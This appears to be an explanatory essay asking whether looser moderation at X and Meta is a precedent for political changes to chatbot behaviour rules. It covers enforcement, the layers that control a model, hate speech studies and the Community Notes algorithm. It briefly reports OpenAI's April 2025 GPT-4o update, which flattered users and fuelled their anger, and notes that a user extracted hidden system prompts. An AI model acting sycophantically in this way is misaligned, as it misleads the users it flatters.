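# Looser content rules at X and Meta as a precedent for political changes to AI behaviour rules

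## Who writes the rules for platforms and chatbots, and who can change them

Private companies write and enforce the rules for what people may post on social media and how chatbots answer, and they can change those rules. Twitter loosened its rules after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its own in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the White House. Chatbots now answer questions about the same disputed subjects, such as elections and vaccines, and Musk also controls the company that makes one of them, Grok. The platform cases therefore look like a precedent for what happens to AI rules when an owner or a government changes. How good a precedent they are depends on how each kind of rule works, who can change it, and how the platforms came to adopt the rules they later dropped.

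### How a platform enforces its rules

A platform's rules begin as a written policy, which the company usually publishes. Meta calls its policy the Community Standards. Content moderation means applying such a policy to what users post. A law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), lists its forms as warning labels, deletion, demotion, and suspending or banning repeat offenders. Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, so its author may never find out. Meta describes its approach as "remove, reduce and inform".

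According to Meta's *Detecting violations*, software finds and removes the vast majority of violating posts before any user reports them, which the industry calls proactive enforcement. More than 15,000 human reviewers, working in over 80 languages, also look at potential violations, and the software learns to recognise violations from their past decisions. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) set out a plan for software to check posts before reviewers did, for every type of violation. It would remove posts by itself when it was nearly certain and help decide which of the rest reviewers should see first.

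Enforcement can change while the written policy stays the same. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI systems would take over much of the work of outside contractors over the next few years, and said that the Community Standards were not changing. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Before the announcement, Meta had already narrowed its proactive searches to illegal and very severe material such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. A post can therefore break the rules and stay up because Meta no longer searches for posts of its kind. In the United States, no outside body has to approve changes to the rules or their enforcement.

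### The layers beneath a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's developer mostly shapes answers before anyone asks a question, using layers of control that differ considerably in how quickly they can be changed and how visible they are.

The bottom layer is the training data, the text from which a model learns. The developer selects and filters it, outsiders rarely see the selection, and a change reaches users only through a model trained afterwards. Developers also generate some of this text. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes how the company's model, Claude, writes practice conversations and ranks possible responses to train later versions. But the developer does not fully control this layer. A commentary, *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, argues that once a company publishes its rules, the rules and discussion of them spread through the text that future models learn from,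 and that nobody can cleanly and silently filter them out. This prediction is plausible, and if it is correct, a company would find it harder to reverse its rules quietly.

The next step is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two steps the company uses for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by other models. Then it writes its own answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on which signals the developer chooses and how heavily it weights each one. These signals can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it fits the company's written rules. Only the developer can do this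 to its own hosted model. In about a year, OpenAI used this training to make five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model.

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a platform's content policy is the set of written rules that guide its fine-tuning. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how instructions are ranked by authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping make a bomb, rank highest, and no user or outside developer can override them. Defaults rank lower, and users and developers can change them. Objectivity is a default, so a user can get a slanted answer, but only by asking for it explicitly.

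Anyone at OpenAI may propose an edit to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that because the ranking of authority now contains all the other rules, whoever holds the top level can change them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, as the final authority on their vision for Claude, but also as "likely to change in important ways".

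Outsiders can see this layer better than any other. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one of a series of dated public versions, and Anthropic promises to keep the current constitution on its website. These documents describe intended behaviour, however, and models may not follow them. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and gives several reasons why its models fall short of it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new situations in unintended ways. A political edit to the specification would therefore not change a model's answers until training caught up. A developer could also change a model's behaviour by retraining it, without editing the document.

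The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is standing text that the operator puts before every conversation, and editing it changes behaviour at once, without retraining. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company updates its prompt periodically and uses it, among other things, to encourage factual and objective discussion. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version that applies to some chats with web search turned off. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose, but outsiders who cannot read the prompt cannot easily check this.

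The last layer consists of output filters, separate software that screens answers and can block them. OpenAI mentions monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that its Model Spec does not describe. The operator can adjust these filters without changing the model, and a user may notice only that no answer arrived.

An episode from April 2025 shows how these layers change in practice. On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger, although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Willison (2025) recounts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current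 system prompts* that outsiders could compare the two prompts only because a user skilled at extracting hidden prompts had copied both. Nobody intended these changes to be political, but someone with political aims could have used the same controls.

### Politics and platform rules before October 2022

Before Musk bought Twitter, political pressure had been changing the large platforms' rules for years, mostly making them more restrictive.

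Platforms introduced many new rules during the pandemic. Facebook began warning users who had shared COVID-19 misinformation in April 2020 and labelled posts about vaccines in early 2021, according to PBS News' *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* (2024). According to staff testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos by October 2020 and extended its policy to claims about vaccines that month. Raskin points out that Trump was president at the time. The platforms also applied misinformation policies to the 2020 election.

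Twitter had long given Donald Trump and other world leaders broad exemptions from its rules on hate speech and personal attacks (PBS News, 2021). After his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter locked his account for 12 hours under its civic integrity policy, and Facebook blocked him until the transfer of power, according to The Week's *Twitter permanently suspends Trump's account*. *Twitter permanently bans Donald Trump due to risk of inciting violence* (Arbel, 2021) reports that Twitter was by then under growing pressure to go further. On 8 January Twitter banned him permanently, citing two new tweets that it judged likely, in context, to inspire more violence. One of them said only that he would not attend the inauguration. Twitter based the ban on a stricter reading of its existing rules and did not need a new one.

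White House staff meanwhile pressed the platforms, in public and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation, according to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts, and the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, discussed election falsehoods with the platforms. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that this amounted to government censorship. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

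Its reading of the evidence partly supports each side. Officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions. But the platforms had "independent incentives" to moderate, and they had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the disputed contacts started. The contacts had also largely subsided by 2022, but the platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules, which suggests that platform rules don't simply follow current outside pressure.

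Conservatives had complained for years that the big technology companies favoured liberal priorities and censored the right. In August 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave them support in a letter to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months to take down COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it. He also conceded that Facebook had been wrong to demote a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter (The Washington Times, 2024). The Biden White House replied that it had encouraged responsible behaviour and left the companies to make their own choices.

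Under Trump, the federal government took up the complaint itself. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that "no president and no movement" had suffered more censorship in recent years than Trump and his supporters. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled with Louisiana and Missouri through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, 2026). The decree forbids the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening platforms with punishment unless they suppress protected speech (quoted in Louisiana Attorney General's Office, *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*). Two months later the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit. In both cases the government already shared the plaintiffs' view, so the settlements add little to the evidence on whether coercion took place.

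The platforms argue that moderation is their own editorial judgment and that the First Amendment protects it. NetChoice, their trade group, welcomed the *Murthy* decision on those grounds. In separate cases that NetChoice brought, the Supreme Court explained that platforms typically exercise their own speech rights when they choose which posts to show, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF. Under this argument, an owner who scraps a rule against hate speech exercises the same right as the predecessor who wrote it.

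### Three claims and two readings

Calling the platform cases a precedent for AI can involve up to three separate claims. The first is that AI developers will rewrite their rules for the same reasons the platforms did, such as a new owner or a government offering favours and making threats. The second is that AI rules will change as quickly and easily as the platforms' rules did. The April 2025 episode makes this believable for a system prompt, but much less so for training data. The third is that the change will have the same effects, which is not obvious, because a platform's rules govern users' posts, while a chatbot's rules govern the output of the company's own product. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and later sections test each one.

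People also disagree about whether the looser rules corrected an earlier bias. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had pressed it over user content. It also offered a way back to creators banned under COVID-19 and election rules that had since lapsed. Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* reported the company's explanation, which was a commitment to free expression "no matter the political atmosphere". On one reading, the old rules leaned left, partly because officials pressed the companies, and dropping them restores some balance.

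Raskin calls the same letter "a coerced confession". The committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees, and by his account none described coercion by the Biden administration. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. If Raskin is right, the change imposes a new bias in favour of whoever now holds power. He is a party to the dispute, and several of the answers he quotes are versions of "not that I can recall", which is weaker than a denial. Still, the employees risked prosecution if they lied, whereas Alphabet's letter was unsworn. Zuckerberg's account does not settle whether officials coerced Alphabet, because it concerns Facebook and officials may well have pushed one company harder than the other.

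If looser rules correct a bias, wrongful removals should fall for users across the political spectrum, and companies should apply the new rules even when they protect critics of the owner or the president. If the looser rules impose a bias, the exceptions should match what the owner or the government wants, even where that contradicts the free-speech reasons given for the change.

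## X after October 2022: staff cuts, restored accounts and hate speech

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and immediately fired many of its top executives. He had accused the company of left-wing bias and promised to moderate less. Over the next six months he cut staff, restored suspended accounts and loosened some rules, mostly in that order. Hate speech rose over the same period, but the rise began before any rules changed, so it is hard to establish how much of it the new rules caused.

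### From the purchase to "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach"

The day after the purchase, Musk promised on Twitter to set up a council on moderation whose members would hold a wide range of views. Until it met, he wrote, the company would make no major content decisions and restore no accounts. On 4 November he fired half of Twitter's employees, including about 15% of the moderation team, according to press figures cited in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the remaining staff were laid off or resigned within a month of the purchase.

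Twitter restored suspended accounts without involving any council. It restored Donald Trump's account within weeks and announced a "general amnesty" for suspended users on 25 November. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, cites press reports of 62,000 restored accounts worldwide, 75 of them with more than a million followers. X gave the regulator a figure of 6,103, which eSafety understands to cover only accounts in Australia. Twitter had suspended 194 of those accounts, about 3%, for hateful conduct. X told the regulator that it had assessed the risk of every account it restored, but that it did not monitor any of them more closely afterwards.

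In a statement of its plans on 30 November, the company told users that "None of our policies have changed" (quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Twitter Renews Commitment to Public Conversation*, 2022), but at around the same time it stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy. In December it disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a board of outside organisations that had advised it on moderation. By the following May it had appointed no other outside advisers, including the council Musk had promised.

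The written rules on threats and hatred changed later and less. On 1 March 2023 Twitter announced a "violent speech" policy that, according to *Twitter’s new policy on violent speech looks a lot like its old* (Ortutay, 2023), was very similar to the rules it replaced. Around 8 April Twitter deleted, without announcement, a sentence in its hateful conduct policy that banned "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals", which means deliberately using the wrong gender or a former name for them. It kept the preceding sentence, quoted in Engadget's *Twitter quietly reversed its policies to allow for intentional deadnaming and misgendering*, which banned targeting people with repeated slurs and degrading stereotypes.

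On 17 April, Twitter announced a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". It said it would put a visible label on tweets that might break its hateful conduct rule, make them harder to find and keep advertisements away from them. Users could object to a label on their tweets, but Twitter did not promise to reply. The company had long hidden some tweets without telling anyone, so the labels made demotion more open. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter had previously removed such tweets, so the policy also softened the penalty.

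### Which rules went and which stayed

*Two years after the takeover* (2024), Adrian Kopps's review for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, compares archived copies of X's policies. The largest cuts he found were to the misinformation rules. X had dropped its policies on COVID-19, its policies on falsehoods about wars and disasters, and its ban on misleading claims about election results. Twitter's old civic integrity policy, which it used to lock Trump's account in January 2021, called for permanent suspension after more than five violations. The new policy mostly limits the reach of posts that break it. Users can still attach corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes.

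X cut parts of its hate speech policy but kept the central ban on attacking people for their race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and other traits. It removed the sentence on misgendering and a line naming women, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people as disproportionate targets of abuse. A rule on pronouns and former names returned in January 2024, which *X quietly revives anti-misgendering policy that Musk dropped last year* (Attenborough, 2024) presented as a reversal. The new rule is narrow, however. It reduces a post's visibility and, in the wording that Kopps quotes, applies only "where required by local laws". Musk blamed a Brazilian court judgment and said it should have no effect outside Brazil.

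X tightened other rules. Its policy on threats used to cover only threats of serious physical harm. It now covers all threats of violence and coded language that incites violence. The child safety policy now covers physical as well as sexual abuse. Kopps concludes that X removed some rules and expanded others, while softening its penalties in most areas.

This selection fits both readings of the changes up to a point. X dropped the rules that conservatives had complained about most, those on COVID-19, elections and transgender people, as a company correcting a bias against conservatives would. But X also came to treat "cisgender", a common term for people who are not transgender, as a slur, according to *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025). Musk's own views on gender easily explain this new restriction, while a general commitment to free speech does not.

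### What the staff cuts removed

In June 2023, the Australian regulator eSafety used its legal powers to require X to explain how it dealt with hate. eSafety found that X had failed to comply, because some of its answers were wrong, incomplete or irrelevant. X gave better answers after the deadline. The staffing figures below are X's own, which it was legally required to provide.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
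|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The 52% fall in directly employed moderators amounts to 56 people. Contractors did nearly all of the moderating, and the combined number of moderators fell from 2,720 to 2,356, or about 13%. That is close to the 15% the press reported after the November layoffs. Twitter lost a far greater share of its safety engineers. Nobody worked solely on hateful conduct at either date, because Twitter left the subject to broader teams.

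Twitter's median time to respond to user reports of hate rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages, where it relied entirely on user reports to find hate. In Australia, it upheld 0.86% of reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and 0.75% in the seven months after, and eSafety saw no significant difference between the two. The low rate in both periods means either that users reported a great many posts that broke no rule or that Twitter let most hateful posts stand. The number of reports rose 23%, from an average of about 3,100 a day in the first period to 3,800 in the second.

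The regulator's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, went further in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, calling it "almost inevitable" that a platform becomes more toxic if it cuts safety staff while restoring thousands of banned accounts. That is a reasonable general expectation, but testing it requires a count of toxic posts, and her figures cover only staff and accounts.

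### How much hate speech rose

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues found that users who posted hateful tweets in October and November 2022 used about four times as much hate speech immediately after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Their count of hateful tweets across the platform roughly doubled. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that eSafety cites, found that antisemitic tweets in English rose from 6,204 to 12,762 a week. These early studies, some of which covered only a few weeks, could have picked up a brief surge rather than a lasting change. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) criticises such counts because they measure how much hate people post but not how other users respond to it or form communities around it.

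The 2025 study by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues covers a much longer period, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, including all of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers collected posts from randomly chosen five-minute windows each day and kept those containing a word from a list of hateful terms. They had built the list for the first study from the vocabulary of hate forums on Reddit, and now dropped one word that people mostly used as a general insult. They then scored each post with software and discarded those unlikely to be toxic or likely to be pornographic.

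To test the filtering, they read 100 random posts from before it and 100 from after it. Clearly harmful posts made up 44 of the unfiltered sample and 91 of the filtered one. The other nine filtered posts were typically people condemning a slur, people reclaiming a slur used against them, or pornography. A 9% error rate would not distort a before-and-after comparison if it stayed about the same. However, the check cannot measure how much hate the method missed, and a word list will miss anything in coded language.

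The estimated number of hateful posts, scaled up to full weeks, rose from an average of 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. Some of this could reflect a busier platform, so the researchers also counted posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell" as a measure of ordinary activity in English. These rose from 17.0 million a week to 18.4 million, or 8%. Dividing the two growth ratios (1.49 by 1.08) gives 1.38, so hate speech rose by roughly 38% relative to ordinary posting.

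Hateful posts surged in April 2023 during a boycott of Bud Light, which had featured a transgender woman, Dylan Mulvaney, in an advertisement. This slightly inflated the overall rise, which is 44% without the worst week, or about 33% relative to ordinary posting. The increase varied by target. Excluding the peak week in each category, posts with transphobic slurs rose from 115 to 418 a week, those with racist slurs from 579 to 822, and those with homophobic slurs from 1,310 to 1,737.

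The absolute numbers are less reliable than the direction of change. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more antisemitic tweets per week than Hickey and colleagues counted hateful posts of every kind, so the totals depend on the method. Hickey and colleagues' data also cover only English, the language of about 31% of posts on X. Twitter cut off their access to its data partway through the project, which left them with a smaller sample of ordinary posts for 2023. Their count ends in June 2023, so it doesn't show how much hate speech is on X now.

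### Musk's claim that fewer people saw it

Musk, by contrast, claimed on 23 November 2022 that after a brief spike, views of hate speech had fallen below their level before the purchase. On 2 December he tweeted that these views "continue to decline, despite significant user growth". He did not explain how the company had identified hate speech.

His claim concerns views, so it could be true even though the number of hateful posts rose, if Twitter showed them to fewer people. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which tracked views moderately well in the 2023 data (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match). Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, from 4,158 to 7,066, mostly because there were more posts. Likes per post rose by only 13%. The paper gives the growth in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another,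 so it is unclear how much of the 70% was specific to hateful posts. Still, likes per hateful post should have fallen if Twitter had been hiding those posts effectively.

In March 2023 Twitter cited an analysis by the software firm Sprinklr, which found that hate speech got 67% fewer views per tweet than other tweets containing slurs. Twitter also told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts, and that a labelled post reached 81% fewer people than a "healthy" one. Both figures may well be right, but they compare different kinds of post after Musk's purchase, rather than hate speech before and after it. The second figure also leaves out hateful posts that Twitter failed to label. The data on likes is evidence against Musk's claim but does not disprove it, and he has offered little evidence for it.

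### Changed rules or weaker enforcement

Changes to the written rules can explain only a little of the rise. Most of the posts that Hickey and colleagues counted used slurs against people for their race, sexuality or gender identity, and the hateful conduct policy prohibited these attacks throughout. Twitter did not change that policy until April 2023, more than five months into the increase, and the misinformation rules it dropped earlier did not cover slurs. Transphobic posts may be an exception, as the researchers think it plausible that Twitter removed fewer of them after deleting the sentence on misgendering. But the deletion came in the same month as the Bud Light boycott, and the study counted posts containing a slur that the deleted sentence did not mention.

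Weaker enforcement fits the timing better, because the layoffs came early and the higher level of hate lasted, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Moderators took two hours longer to answer reports about tweets and upheld almost the same small share of them. The loss of four-fifths of the safety engineers may have mattered more, since a platform depends on software to find violations that nobody reports, but X has not said how many hateful posts its software caught before and after. In advertising, *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* found that Twitter already policed adult advertisements poorly before the purchase and did worse afterwards, which the paper attributes to lax enforcement and a lack of moderators. However, Twitter also relaxed the policy itself, so weaker enforcement may not be the only cause.

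*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) comes closest to measuring enforcement directly. Tweets posted in September 2022 were checked in February 2023 to see which had disappeared. Scam tweets were far more likely than others to be gone, but there was no significant difference for hateful tweets, including violent ones. Twitter could evidently remove material in bulk when it tried. Musk bought the company during those five months, so the result cannot show whether the old management or the new one neglected hate speech. But together with the 0.86% of Australian reports that Twitter upheld before he arrived, it suggests that there was less enforcement to lose than the staff cuts imply.

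Neither explanation accounts for the start of the rise, because Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech was already increasing just before Musk took over. They suspect that users expected him to allow it. The US midterm elections were also approaching. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) found an increase in such rhetoric as early as September 2022, when Musk had agreed to buy Twitter but did not yet control it. The paper measures hostility towards political opponents and other groups, which is a broader category than hate speech.

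Other evidence suggests that users responded to the new owner before he had changed much. Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, cites a monitoring group's finding that users of the message board 4chan urged one another to post slurs on Twitter, where use of one racist slur rose by nearly 500% in 12 hours. Barrie also tracked 961 accounts with close links to far-right networks. After the purchase, their retweets rose by 70%, adjusted for how often they tweeted, compared with 28% for other accounts. All of these users had bought a verification badge in November, but the badge did not increase their retweets further. Barrie thinks a newly sympathetic audience became active, although he cannot rule out a contribution from Twitter's ranking algorithm.

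The increase in hate speech lasted until at least May 2023, whereas a rush of users testing the limits would explain only a brief spike. By then Twitter had weaker enforcement and thousands of restored accounts, and many users had left for rivals such as Mastodon, which changed the mix of people posting. Lost enforcement capacity probably contributed more than the rule changes, because the rules against slurs hardly changed. To measure how much it contributed, researchers would need weekly counts of the hateful posts that Twitter's software and moderators removed before and after the purchase, and only X has those.

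## Community Notes: how the algorithm works and what it achieves

While X was dropping its rules on misleading posts, it expanded Community Notes. Users write short notes that add context to a post, other users rate those notes, and an algorithm selects which ones everyone sees. A published note appears under the post, which stays up. Meta adopted the idea in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. On both companies' platforms, ordinary users now do work that staff or professional fact-checkers used to do.

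### From majority vote to bridging

Twitter began testing Community Notes in the United States on 25 January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter's own staff. At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group of like-minded users could exploit. Twitter replaced this rule on 28 February 2022, eight months before Musk bought the company, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). It switched to a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

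The main change under Musk was scale. Fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote notes for most of the system's first two years, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). After Musk bought Twitter, the company renamed the system and opened it to one country after another. More than 20,000 people a month were writing notes by the end of 2023, and about 40,000 by late 2024, when users anywhere in the world could join. By June 2026, 1.4 million users had written or rated at least one note.

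### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then searches for the values that best predict all of these ratings with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The letter u stands for the user who rates and n for the note.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
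- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, meaning the approval that the other terms don't explain. This is the note's score.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, with zero in the middle.

The algorithm infers raters' positions from their past ratings, placing people close together if they tend to rate the same notes alike. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but the resulting scale lines up with left and right in 13 countries, according to research cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026).

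The product f_u·f_n stops raters on one side from getting a note shown on their own. Suppose a note sits at +0.5. The product adds 0.5 to the predicted rating for a rater at +1 and subtracts 0.5 for a rater at −1. If only raters on the positive side approve of the note, the algorithm can account for their approval by placing the note on their side, and i_n stays low. If raters on both sides approve, the note's position can't account for it, because any position that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other, so the algorithm has to raise i_n instead.

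The fitting process strengthens this effect because it penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large values of the positions (0.15 against 0.03). The algorithm therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever possible.

In X's core model, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Further checks include a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

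The penalty also holds down the score of any note with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

i_n = r·k / (k + 8.97)

k is the number of ratings, and r is the average approval per rating left after subtracting the other terms. The table gives the score for three values of r.

| Average remaining approval (r) | Score at 10 ratings | At 18 | At 36 | At 100 | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
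|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 | never |

A slightly less popular note thus needs twice as many ratings, and a note with r = 0.4 gets closer to the threshold without ever reaching it. This prevents the system from publishing a note just because a handful of people liked it, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in his reconstruction of the core model. A third had high enough average approval and were held back only by too few ratings. Many will never get enough, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

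The two thresholds are still the core of the system, but X has since added other ways for a note to pass. A second model, introduced in late 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings, and X uses separate versions for newer countries and smaller languages.

### Few notes, and late ones

X publishes about 9% to 10% of the notes that people write. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find that the share has broadly fallen since May 2024. Raters reject very few notes outright. Of the notes written since January 2024, 87% were still waiting for more ratings, or for ratings from a wider range of people. People can propose several notes for the same post, so the share of posts that get a published note is a little higher. Bertani and colleagues put it at about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note.

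A published note can still disappear, because users keep rating it and its status can change for two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30% later disappeared. Once a note became visible, people who shared its author's viewpoint rated it more positively, and people with opposing viewpoints rated it more negatively. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than others.

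Notes reduce resharing when they appear, but much less if they arrive late. Laprevotte cites three studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrives after about 48 hours. The average delay is 26 hours, while a post on X collects half its reposts in about six hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a shorter median delay, but it was still more than 15 hours.

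These delays greatly reduce the overall benefit of notes. Laprevotte reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it cuts the post's total engagement by only about a tenth. Most misleading posts never get a note. This rough calculation is consistent with an earlier study he cites, which found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation as the programme expanded.

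Notes seem to be accurate on COVID-19 vaccines, the one subject where experts have checked them closely. Medical professionals examined 205 notes on the vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. This result doesn't show how accurate notes are on political disputes, where there is often no comparable body of expertise.

### Who writes the notes

Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all published notes on X. Turnover is high and rising. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator (2025), a publication that covers online deception, found that people wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

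Authors may give up because nobody sees their notes. Laprevotte repeats a common claim that people whose first note is published are far more likely to write another, citing a study by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, but the result in the current version of that study is much less certain. It compares newcomers whose first note narrowly passed the threshold for publication with those who narrowly missed it. Publication raised the chance of writing again by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. When a fault briefly hid all notes on X in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so evidently many people keep contributing even when the public can't see their notes.

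X has accepted notes from AI writers since July 2025, although humans still do the rating. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes in that period, and X published 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. These figures somewhat overstate the AI accounts' advantage, because about 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and AI accounts cannot write notes of that kind. Excluding those notes would raise the human figure to 11% at most, which is still well below the AI figure.

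AI accounts' share of notes then grew quickly. Indicator reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that people "clearly value" these notes, and the ratings support him. But Community Notes began as a way to bring more voices into fact-checking, and it now depends on a few anonymous operators for half of the notes it publishes.

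Human and AI note writers both draw on professional fact-checkers to some extent. Research summarised in *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes, and 7% of published ones, link to a fact-checking organisation. X publishes 12% of the notes that cite a professional fact-check, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Stewart and colleagues call the overall reliance minimal. On these figures, Community Notes could continue without professional fact-checkers, but it would lose some of its most persuasive sources. Meta's decision to stop paying US fact-checkers makes the loss of fact-checkers more likely, because Meta was one of the industry's two largest sources of revenue in 2024.

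### Politics and the limits of a single scale

Because a note needs approval from both sides, the system works best on subjects where people can agree. ISD found that about half of the notes it studied were on posts about lifestyle, culture and other light subjects, while accurate, well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. This is partly a deliberate trade-off, since a lower approval threshold would let more partisan notes through.

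The single scale of viewpoints also misses differences among people with similar politics. Two conservatives may differ sharply in how far they trust health agencies, official statistics and the mainstream press, but the algorithm places them at about the same point, so it gives a note no credit for winning over both. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 213 million ratings and found that a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved its predictions of ratings not used to fit it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

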